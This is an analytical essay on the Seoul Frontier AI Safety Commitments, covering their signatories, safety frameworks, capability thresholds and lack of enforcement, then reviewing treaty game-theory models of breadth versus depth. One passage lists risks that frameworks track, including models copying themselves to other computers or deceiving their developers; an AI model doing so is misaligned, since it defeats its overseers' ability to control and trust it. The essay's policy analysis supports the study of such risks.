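# Breadth versus depth in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

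## What was promised in Seoul, and by whom

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises about severe risks from the most advanced AI models. Sixteen AI developers made them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined in February 2025. The main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. In this framework, a developer states how it will judge whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and what it will do in that case. The signatories include the best-known American laboratories and also firms from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the agreement a "world first" in the UK government's press release on the summit's opening day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

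### From Bletchley to Seoul

The Seoul meeting was the second in a series. The first took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement on the safety of advanced AI.

Companies were involved in the summit series from the start. In September 2023 the British technology secretary asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and on 27 October Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI did so, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which lists practices that developers could adopt. The first is "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer decides in advance what levels of danger will require added safeguards,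 and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready. At the Bletchley summit, participants pressed all developers of frontier models to consider publishing such policies. Several participants also suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

The UK government (2023) announced the timetable for the next two summits as the first one closed. South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France would host a full in-person one after a year.

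South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak chaired a video meeting of leaders, at which a few companies reported on what they had done since Bletchley. Ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, a general statement in favour of cooperation on AI. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the text. On the second day, ministers met in Seoul. Twenty-seven countries and the EU set a goal of drawing up proposals for shared risk thresholds before the French summit, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes.

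The company commitments are separate from both of these statements. The two host governments announced them, but only the firms are parties to them. Zhipu AI, a Chinese firm, signed on the first day, while China, whose officials came to Seoul, is not listed among the signatories of the ministers' statement from the second day.

Attendance in Seoul was lower than at Bletchley, and the press paid less attention. In *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson saw some merit in the criticism that the hosts had diluted the meeting by adding "innovation" and "inclusivity" to an agenda that had been about safety. French officials told them that safety would be only one of five topics at the French summit. That summit, which the French named the AI Action Summit, opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, about three months later than planned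 at Bletchley. The sixteen firms' frameworks were due there, so the firms had a little under nine months to write them.

### Frontier models, frameworks, thresholds and mitigations

The signatories define frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as the most advanced models. General-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, can write, program and answer questions, unlike a program that only plays chess. The commitments apply only to frontier models, and a model at the frontier in May 2024 will have fallen well behind two years later.

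A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September, eight months before Seoul. In METR's 2024 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, since updated, the most common risks are help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some firms also consider whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, or deceive its developers.

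A threshold is the point at which a risk or capability counts as intolerable under a framework unless the developer mitigates it. The signatories may define their thresholds by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model. Most published frameworks use capability thresholds. These are practical because a developer can test for a capability before anyone is harmed, whereas the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened is very hard to estimate.

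A mitigation is a measure that lowers a risk. Some mitigations control how a model is used. For example, the developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, watch for misuse, or give only vetted customers access to the most dangerous functions. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't control its use.

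In outline, a developer with a framework is supposed to write down its thresholds before it has a model that reaches them, and to name the mitigations each one requires. It should test new models against the thresholds during training and before release. If a model reaches one, the developer should put the mitigations in place and assess the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, it should withhold the model or stop work on it. The UK government had described much the same sequence in its October 2023 paper, and recommended thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them.

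OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a threshold works in practice. The company's Preparedness Framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and it restricted who could use the model's strongest functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful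 cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the assessment and decided on the response. It can also change the rule. Two weeks before the announcement, it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The promise

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text of the commitments, which fills about two pages. The signatories' main promise, which comes first, is to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly and to show how they have done so by each publishing a safety framework "focused on severe risks" in time for the summit in France. The UK government's press release added that the publication requirement applied to firms that had not already published a framework, so a developer that had published one had already met the main promise.

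Eight paragraphs follow, with Roman numerals, under three headings that the signatories call outcomes:

- **Outcome 1** (paragraphs I to V): organisations effectively identify, assess and manage risks when they develop and deploy frontier models. The thresholds and mitigations belong here, and so does the promise that attracted the most notice, not to develop or deploy a model at all if its developer cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.
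- **Outcome 2** (paragraph VI): organisations are accountable for developing and deploying their models safely, which is a matter of internal governance, roles and resources.
- **Outcome 3** (paragraphs VII and VIII): organisations are appropriately transparent to outsiders, governments among them, about their approach to safety.

Alongside the framework, the signatories affirmed a list of what they called current best practices. It includes red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and giving users ways to tell when a picture or recording is AI-generated. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly.

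### The signatories

TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home country of each of the first sixteen signatories, and MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation, identified the four that joined later.

| Region | Signed on 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI (United States); Cohere (Canada) | Magic, NVIDIA (United States) |
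| Europe | Mistral AI (France) | none |
| Middle East | G42, Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) | none |
| Asia | Naver, Samsung Electronics (South Korea); Zhipu AI (China) | MiniMax, 01.AI (China) |

xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, and Inflection AI is a start-up that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman helped set up. Cohere and Mistral AI build language models. G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute, also in the Emirates, is a research body that releases its language models openly. Naver is a South Korean internet company. Zhipu AI develops large language models with money from Alibaba companies, Tencent and Xiaomi.

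Nine of the sixteen organisations had already put their names to a similar statement at Bletchley, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), in which governments and developers agreed on the importance of working together on tests of new models. They were Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The seven added in Seoul in May 2024 were Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of these, only IBM is American, so the change in membership was mostly geographic.

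The public learned of the other four signatories only on Friday 7 February 2025, when the UK government updated its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), with a note that it had added organisations to the list. Their promise fell due at the Paris summit, which began the following Monday. The firms may have agreed earlier. The British technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment. NVIDIA makes the chips on which most developers train and run their models. Magic, in California, works on automating research and coding. MiniMax, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent, makes language models and chatbots that play characters. 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source models. MiniMax and 01.AI raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three.

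The UK government, a host of the summit, described the original sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That description fitted the American companies far better than the Chinese ones. Alibaba and Tencent had invested in signatories but did not sign themselves. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose free chatbot caused NVIDIA's share price to fall sharply in the weeks before the Paris summit, was not among the sixteen either.

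### No monitor and no penalty

The commitments are voluntary, as the signatories state in the first paragraph of the text. Nobody is responsible for checking whether a firm has published a framework, whether the framework covers what the eight paragraphs call for, or whether the firm follows it. The agreement sets no penalty for a firm that does none of these things. It also has no secretariat, no complaints procedure, and no provision for removing a signatory.

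Several people who welcomed the commitments at the time saw them as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, hoped they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, expected, more modestly, that they would help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

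There was already some reason for caution about such promises. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three of them had not yet given the British AI Safety Institute that access. A month later, Computer Weekly cited the report in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* and asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry answered that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves". A six-month delay is weaker grounds for caution than a refusal, but it involved some of the same firms and a promise with fewer parts.

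Twenty developers from six countries had signed by the time the Paris summit opened. Did so many sign because the promise was undemanding, and how much was it worth?

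## Why agreements that many will join tend to ask for little

Economists and political scientists have asked much the same question about treaties since the early 1990s. Treaties resemble the Seoul commitments in that no outside authority can force anyone to sign, or to comply after signing. An agreement therefore works only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that its members join and keep it because doing so is in their interest. This is hard to arrange when outsiders also benefit. If twenty countries cut their pollution, the twenty-first breathes cleaner air without cutting its own, which economists call free riding.

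An agreement's breadth is how many of the relevant actors join it and how much of the relevant activity they account for. Its depth is how much it changes its members' behavior compared with what they would have done without it. According to much of the literature, negotiators can usually get more of one only by accepting less of the other.

### High compliance and easy treaties

The definition of depth comes from a dispute about why states keep their promises. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, had found that states nearly always comply with their treaties, even though other states rarely punish those that don't. They concluded that punishment matters little, that most breaches come from vague wording, weak administration or sudden changes in circumstances, and that the remedy is advice and help. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in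 *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but rejected the conclusion that punishment matters little.

They explained why with a story about a school board. A music teacher complains in a journal that budget cuts are ruining school orchestras. To check, a board member who supported the cuts attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a rival district that has kept its funding. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals do nothing for an orchestra. But her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces to avoid embarrassing themselves, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't judge the effect of rehearsals from her count until she allows for the difficulty of the music.

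Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean that states will keep any promise they make, or that they make only promises that are easy to keep, and nobody can tell which from the compliance record alone.

Downs and his co-authors proposed measuring a treaty's difficulty by its depth, meaning how far states must change their conduct from what it would have been without the treaty. Nobody can observe that baseline, so they suggested using either the state of affairs when the treaty was signed or a projection of the trend up to that point. The choice can change how deep a treaty appears. Suppose that a country's emissions are already falling by 3 percent a year and it promises to keep cutting them at that rate. The promise looks substantial when measured from the level at signing, but it has no depth when measured from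 the trend.

What a treaty requires can differ from what its members do. Downs and his co-authors measured the requirement, because observers judge compliance against it. Both measures are useful. Depth on paper is how far the text requires members to depart from what they would have done without the treaty, and depth in practice is how far they actually do. Either can vary from one member to the next, as it did at Seoul, where some developers already had a framework.

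Downs and colleagues applied this measure to some well-known treaties that states had kept. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building no more of them, and it let the Soviet Union finish the ones it had begun. Its successor, SALT II, left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. For the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, they pointed out that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and they cited other researchers who thought the polluters had been ready to make those cuts anyway.

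START, a later arms treaty, did not fit this pattern, because it cut the warheads it covered by 40 percent without strong enforcement. Downs and his co-authors conceded that such agreements exist, but doubted that START was as deep as it looked, since the baseline came from a Soviet political system that was disappearing. They wrote that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards. This is a fair point, but the choice of baseline is open to argument, and an analyst who expects a treaty to be shallow can often find a baseline that makes it look shallow.

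### Depth and punishment

Downs and his co-authors also gave a reason why states would avoid deep treaties. In their model, two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent. Both gain if both cut, but each gains more if only the other cuts. A treaty holds only if cheating brings a large enough loss later, so each country threatens to go back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods if the other cheats. In the model, a payoff in the next period is worth 95 percent as much as the same payoff now, which corresponds to an interest rate of 5 percent.

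For a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent, a threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating. As the cut deepens, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty, so the punishment has to last longer. The deepest cut that the two countries can sustain is 37.19 percent, which requires a threat of endless punishment. Both would be better off with a deeper cut, but neither could trust the other to keep it. The exact figure depends on the numbers in the example, but the relationship between depth and punishment holds more generally. It implies that governments that are unwilling or unable to punish each other will write shallow treaties and then comply with them.

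If this is right, enforcement should grow as rules become more demanding, and in trade it did. Under the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which came with much deeper cuts in trade barriers, set deadlines for rulings, which take effect unless every member objects. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) found the same pattern across a set of environmental agreements, with a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the extent of enforcement. This fits the theory well but cannot show that enforcement made the deeper promises possible, because states that already meant to keep a demanding promise may have been more willing to accept penalties for breaking it.

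The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s shows what can happen to a deep agreement that lacks enforcement. According to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, arms control scholars regard it as both the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most violations. It set a limit of 33,000 tons for aircraft carriers converted from other warships, but two American ones were closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

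### When keeping a promise pays

The tariff model has two countries, so it does not cover breadth. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), a survey of the theory of climate agreements, includes a simple model with any number of members. Each member's contribution, x, is how far it cuts its emissions below the level it would choose on its own, so x measures depth.

A member gains c for every unit that each of the others contributes. With m members, it receives c(m − 1)x in every period. Its own contribution costs it (b/2)x². Because the cost depends on the square of x, doubling the contribution quadruples the cost, so that small steps are cheap and large ones expensive. A member that keeps its promise gets the difference:

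c(m − 1)x − (b/2)x²

If one member contributes nothing for a period while the others keep their promises, it saves the cost of its own contribution, (b/2)x², and still benefits from theirs. The others then notice, and from the next period on nobody contributes, so the member permanently loses the benefits of the agreement.

Whether the saving is worth it depends on how much the member cares about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on a payoff one period later. Adding up all future periods, keeping the promise pays only if

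δ ≥ bx / (2c(m − 1))

The right-hand side is the least weight members can place on the future if the agreement is to survive. It rises with x, so a deeper promise needs more patient members. It falls with m, because a member with more partners has more to lose if the agreement collapses. A promise of a given depth is therefore easier to keep when more members join.

An example with b and c both equal to 1 shows how breadth and depth can still compete. Harstad describes a world with two types of country, some willing to contribute a lot and others only a little. Suppose four keen countries are willing to contribute 3 each, the amount that maximizes their joint payoff, while sixteen reluctant countries will contribute at most 0.25 each. The keen four can form a deep agreement by themselves, or all twenty can form one in which each contributes 0.25.

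| | Four members giving 3 each | Twenty members giving 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Total contributions | 12 | 5 |
| What a member gains from the others | 9 | 4.75 |
| What its own contribution costs | 4.5 | 0.03 |
| What it is left with | 4.5 | 4.72 |
| Least weight on the future needed | 0.5 | 0.007 |

The keen four are slightly better off in the broad agreement, although total contributions fall by more than half, because they lose some of the benefit but avoid nearly all of the cost. Sixteen is the smallest number of newcomers that makes the switch worthwhile, since with fifteen each of the four would get 4.47. The broad agreement is also far easier to keep. It holds even if members give the next period less than 1 percent of the weight they give the present one.

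Each of the sixteen reluctant countries, by contrast, would do better if the four went ahead on their own. It would enjoy the full 12 units of contributions without contributing, which is more than twice what it gets in the broad agreement. Light terms alone therefore do not explain why it would join. It would have a reason to join if the four refused to act without it, since there would then be no agreement and its payoff would be zero. Even so, once the other nineteen have joined and intend to carry on regardless, it would do better by 0.03 to stay out. Something as minor as slight embarrassment at being the only absentee would be enough to offset that gain.

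Harstad notes another possible agreement besides the two in the table, in which the keen countries keep contributing 3 while the reluctant ones contribute 0.25. This would leave each of the four keen countries with 8.5. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that the supposed conflict between breadth and depth comes from assuming that every member must adopt the same policy.

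Suppose that members in Harstad's model cannot easily see what the others are doing, so each breach has only a one-in-four chance of being discovered, and an undiscovered breach has no consequences. The minimum weight that members must place on the future to keep complying then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the deep agreement. In the broad one it rises from 0.007 to about 0.03, which still requires hardly any patience. An agreement without a monitor can therefore hold up quite well if it requires little of its members.

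### How modest terms enlarge an agreement

The assumption so far has been that a single breach ends the whole agreement, a severe threat that members may not want to carry out. When one country declines to join a climate treaty, the others usually go ahead without it and perhaps do a little less. Economists often model this as a two-step game. Each country first decides whether to join, and the members then choose the contributions that maximize their joint payoff, while outsiders contribute nothing.

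In Harstad's model, the best contribution for a group of m members is c(m − 1)/b each, because every unit benefits m − 1 others. The best contribution per member therefore grows with the size of the group. With b and c equal to 1, it is 2 in a group of three, 3 in a group of four, and 19 in a group of twenty. Costs grow with the square of the contribution, so membership of a large group soon becomes very costly.

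In a group of four, each member receives 9 from the others and gives up 4.5, for a net gain of 4.5. If one country leaves, the other three lower their contributions to 2 each. The country that left then receives 6 and gives up nothing, so it is better off outside. In a group of three, each member receives 4 and gives up 2, for a net gain of 2. If one leaves, the other two contribute 1 each, so it still gains 2 and has no reason to leave. Three is therefore the largest stable group, whatever the values of b and c.

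The result conflicts with the fact that many treaties have far more than three members. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, suggested that the members of such treaties agree on modest targets instead of aiming for the highest joint payoff. Modest targets may attract enough members to make the treaty more successful overall.

Harstad expresses the idea with a single number, w, the weight each member gives to every other member's interests when it decides what to contribute. At w = 1 members count each other's interests as much as their own, and at w = 0 they ignore each other's interests. Each member then contributes w(m − 1)c/b, so a lower w means a shallower agreement for a group of a given size.

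The size of the largest stable group follows in a few lines. With b and c equal to 1, each member contributes w(m − 1). It receives that amount from m − 1 others and pays half its square, which leaves it with

(m − 1)²(w − w²/2)

If it leaves, the remaining m − 1 members contribute w(m − 2) each, and it receives

w(m − 1)(m − 2)

Staying is at least as good as leaving if the first amount is no smaller than the second. Dividing both by w(m − 1) gives (m − 1)(1 − w/2) ≥ m − 2, which simplifies to

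m ≤ 1 + 2/w

At w = 1 the limit is three members, as before. For twenty members, w must be at most 2/19 (about 0.1). The table compares the two groups with the outcome that would be best for all twenty.

| | Three members, w = 1 | Twenty members, w = 2/19 | The ideal for twenty members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each member | 2 | 2 | 19 |
| Total contributions | 6 | 40 | 380 |
| What each member is left with | 2 | 36 | 180.5 |
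| Does the group hold together? | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member contributes 2 in both stable groups. A lower w would reduce each member's contribution if the group stayed the same size, but it also makes the group larger, and the two effects cancel out. Measured by departure from the baseline, the twenty-member agreement is therefore no shallower than the three-member one. It looks shallow because each member contributes only about a tenth of the ideal amount, so the group achieves little of what twenty members could achieve together.

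The total is also much higher than in the small group, whereas in the earlier example the broad agreement cut the total from 12 to 5. In that example four countries were committed to a deep agreement, so admitting newcomers replaced a large effort with a small one. Here a deep agreement could never have had more than three members, so the newcomers add to a small effort. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004), an earlier version of the argument, proved a related result for identical countries. If an ambitious agreement already exists, outsiders will join it on lighter terms only if total emissions fall, because otherwise they would pay a cost and get nothing in return. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a group of three has to lower its ambition to 65 percent before two more countries will join. If no agreement already exists, Finus could not rule out that countries would settle for a modest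 scheme that does worse than an ambitious one.

The comparison therefore depends on how many countries would join whatever the terms, and Harstad accounts for this. Suppose ten of the twenty would. If those ten formed their own group and fully counted each other's interests, each would be left with 40.5, more than the 36 it gets from the modest agreement among all twenty. If only nine were committed, each would be left with 32, and the modest agreement would be better for them. Light terms serve the members best when few countries are committed and there are many others to attract.

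Harstad uses the model to explain the history of climate agreements. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding emission cuts for 37 countries, whereas under the Paris Agreement of 2015 about 195 countries chose their own. He suggests that this change in procedure lowered w. A country that writes its own pledge will not count everyone else's interests fully, but it may still promise a little more than it would like because it fears the others will otherwise reject the agreement. The account is plausible, but Harstad himself points out that we can't learn much from only two agreements. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2022), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, compare agreements over time. In their model, a small group whose members cooperate only partially can grow large over the years, but the agreements that last are narrow and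 deep.

### Consensus treaties

The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion by asking when a threat to punish is believable. In the climate models, countries punish a cheat by suspending their own contributions, which hurts the punishers too. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, requires an agreement to satisfy "collective rationality", meaning that the countries that have to punish must not prefer, as a group, to forgive the cheat and carry on. The more of them there are, the more they lose by punishing, so members of a large group know the threat is empty.

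From this Barrett derived that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation falls as the total gains from cooperation rise. All of the world's 200 or so countries can sustain it only when the gains are small, or in his words "when a global agreement isn't really needed".

Barrett also thought that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom had conflated compliance, which concerns what members do after signing, with free riding, which concerns whether countries sign at all. International law expects states to keep their treaties but doesn't require them to join any. When Barrett assumed that every country always keeps its word, the number that would cooperate didn't change in an important class of cases. A country cannot harm the others more by cheating than it could by leaving, so an agreement that deters members from leaving also deters them from cheating.

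In *Consensus Treaties*, Barrett (2002) then asks what countries should do if deep cooperation by everyone is out of reach. He considers a treaty that every country must join. Negotiators choose the contribution that gives the countries the highest combined payoff without causing any of them to stay out. He finds that countries will often do better with such a treaty, which he calls "broad but shallow", than with a "narrow but deep" one.

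The finding depends on two assumptions. Barrett weakens the usual standard of rationality somewhat, which allows a larger group to hold together than his earlier theory would. He also makes full participation a condition of the treaty, so the negotiators cannot leave out a few countries to ask more of the rest. Other theorists have questioned whether countries have to choose between breadth and depth at all. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, find that sufficiently patient countries do not.

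When 195 countries agreed on the Paris climate text, Barrett wondered whether they had managed it only because the agreement required very little of them. In *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* (Barrett, 2015), he called the agreement self-enforcing because it was voluntary, and said that keeping warming within its 2-degree goal would take much larger cuts than countries had pledged. He couldn't easily tell whether the pledges would improve on business as usual, because nobody observes what countries would have done without them. But his laboratory experiments with Astrid Dannenberg suggest that a voluntary agreement can lose depth at three stages. Groups that set a collective goal and made voluntary pledges chose goals that were too weak, pledged less than the goals required, and then contributed less than they had pledged.

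### When the members are firms

All of these models describe states, and Barrett warned in 1998 against carelessly applying his theory to firms. Where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract and sue anyone who breaks it, so their agreement need not be self-enforcing. Where the law forbids cooperation, they may be unable to negotiate openly. The Seoul commitments fall between these cases. The firms made them in public, but a rival cannot sue a firm for ignoring them, so in this respect the signatories are like states.

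Firms may have different reasons for signing than countries, though. In the climate models, a country gains only from what the others contribute. A firm may also gain from signing itself, through its standing with customers, governments or its own staff. Economists have applied a similar idea to states. They assumed that outsiders lose more reputation as more states sign, and found that larger groups then hold together. Finus thought this result followed almost directly from the assumption, and the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol made him doubt that reputation outweighs self-interest among states.

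For firms, reputation may count for more. In the example of the keen four, a contribution of 0.25 costs a member about 0.03, so almost any gain in reputation would cover it. A contribution of 3 costs 4.5, which would take a gain 144 times as large to cover. Reputation could therefore supply the missing reason for the reluctant sixteen to join, but only if the terms are light. It is also a weaker reason to keep a promise than to make one, because a signature is public, while outsiders may find it hard to see whether a firm has done what it promised. In that case, most of the gain comes on the day of signing.

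Competition can discourage caution, because a developer that delays a model to work on safeguards may lose sales to a competitor that releases one. Downs observes that domestic firms similarly fear being held to standards that firms in rival states will escape, and that a formal procedure with strong penalties reassures them more than a vague expectation that others will retaliate.

Harstad's model leaves out competition for customers, but it is simple to add. If a member that breaks its promise also takes sales from the others, worth as much as the contribution it abandoned, members must place more weight on the future to keep their promises. The minimum weight rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 in the agreement among the four keen members, and from 0.007 to about 0.06 in the broad agreement. Competition makes both agreements harder to keep, but the broad one is still easy to keep because it asks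 for little.

Competitors outside the agreement are a greater problem for the keen four, because those competitors can take their sales in every period. If each member lost sales worth 3, it would be left with 1.5 instead of 4.5, and the broad agreement's 4.72 would be far more attractive. Keen firms therefore have a stronger reason than keen states to want their closest rivals inside, even on light terms. They also have reason to care which firms join as well as how many, since one strong competitor that stays out could cost them more than a dozen small signatories would bring.

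## When breadth and depth do not trade off

The trade-off between breadth and depth weakens when members can promise different amounts, as when Harstad's keen countries promise a lot and the reluctant ones a little. Gilligan developed this idea into a full theory of bargaining and concluded that the trade-off disappears for a wide class of problems. His argument is directly relevant to the Seoul commitments, under which each signatory writes its own safety framework.

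### One limit for everyone

Gilligan starts from a model that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom published in 1998 in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. Eleven states pollute the same body of water. Each has a preferred level of pollution for itself, and the states that join a treaty vote on a single limit for all members. The limit preferred by the member in the middle wins, because a majority prefers it to any higher or lower limit. The original model used a two-thirds majority, but Gilligan says this doesn't change the main point.

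Suppose the preferred levels run from 1 for the cleanest state to 11 for the dirtiest. If all eleven join, the limit is 6. If only the five cleanest join, it is 3. Adding the other six states doubles the limit, so broader membership makes the agreement shallower.

A stricter limit does not always make a deeper agreement, though. The small treaty's limit of 3 affects only the states at 4 and 5, which cut a total of 3 units. The large treaty's limit of 6 affects the five dirtiest states, which cut 15. The average cut per member is 0.6 units in the small treaty and about 1.4 in the large one, so the large treaty is deeper when measured from the baseline. Gilligan similarly points out that a small treaty gets more from the states that were already fairly clean and nothing from the others. He also notes that the model oddly allows the cleanest members to pollute more than before, up to the limit,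 and still comply.

Some agreements do set one policy for everyone. The European Community has had a common tariff on outside goods since the late 1950s, which forced some members to raise their own tariffs. When the tariff on frozen chicken rose, the United States retaliated in a dispute known as the Chicken War. A currency union has a single money supply, and while European countries were planning theirs, they debated whether a "hard core" of countries should join first.

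Gilligan thinks many other treaties are different. The Montreal and Kyoto protocols set different limits for different countries, and the founders of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) showed no wish to keep reluctant states out, admitting India, one of the most protectionist countries in the world. The GATT's 23 original members made up about 60 percent of the market economies. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which accounted for 82 percent of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

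### Bargaining over separate limits

Suppose three states share a lake, and two are keen to limit pollution while the third is reluctant. The reluctant state wants to keep polluting but doesn't want the others to pollute. Loosening the keen states' limits does nothing to attract it, because it wants a loose limit for itself.

In Gilligan's model, a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, naming the states it wants to invite and a separate limit for each. If they all accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, everyone pollutes as before for that period, and a proposer is again chosen at random. Once a treaty is in force, members punish a cheat by returning to their old pollution levels for a fixed time. The proposer wants the others to cut as much as possible, but it must leave each of them at least as well off as that state could expect to be after refusing, and it must make the treaty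 attractive enough that they will keep it.

Gilligan works through a case with five states. Without a treaty, states 1 to 4 would each pollute 1 unit and state 5 would pollute 2. A state's loss is the square of the gap between its own pollution and the level it prefers, plus the squares of the other states' pollution. State 1 is the proposer.

| | No treaty | All five join | State 5 stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
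| Pollution of state 1 | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Pollution of states 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| Pollution of state 5 | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total pollution | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |
| Loss of state 1 | 7 | 2.06 | 4.62 |
| Loss of states 2, 3 and 4, each | 7 | 2.87 | 5.32 |
| Loss of state 5 | 4 | 0.739 | 0.549 |

When all five join, state 5 cuts its pollution by about a third, while states 2, 3 and 4 cut theirs by 89 percent. These three accept the larger cuts because they suffer more without a treaty than state 5 does. When state 5 stays out, total pollution rises from 2.182 to 3.465. About half of the increase comes from state 5, which goes back to polluting 2 units. The rest comes from states 2, 3 and 4, which now cut by only 67 percent. The proposer cuts slightly more, but far too little to make up the difference.

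States 2, 3 and 4 cut pollution more when state 5 is in the agreement because its cut makes them better off than they need to be to sign. The proposer can therefore ask state 2 to cut a little more, and it will still sign. That extra cut also benefits states 3 and 4, so the proposer can ask more of them too, and their cuts in turn benefit state 2. These gains shrink as pollution falls, so at some point the proposer prefers to take part of the benefit by polluting a little more itself.

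State 5, however, would rather stay out, since its loss is 0.739 inside the treaty and 0.549 outside. It signs only because the model requires unanimity, so if it refuses, nobody cuts anything in that period and its loss is 4. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation. Real treaties usually take effect once a substantial number of countries have ratified them, so a reluctant state can often let the others go ahead and still benefit from the cleaner water. Without the unanimity rule, state 5 is in the same position as Harstad's sixteen reluctant countries. Gilligan has a good answer to the claim that reluctant members dilute everyone else's promises, but he assumes away much of the problem of getting them to join.

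He also assumes that every state knows how costly a cut would be for every other. *Designing the Optimal International Climate Agreement with Variability in Commitments* (2021) drops this assumption. A government usually knows its own costs better than outsiders do, so a country that could cut emissions cheaply may exaggerate its costs to get an easier target. Harrison and Lagunoff had earlier found that the best workable agreement in this situation gives every country the same quota, which brings the trade-off back. Separate quotas become workable again if an international body can investigate countries' claims about their costs. The body needs only a small capacity to investigate if it can also make staying out very expensive.

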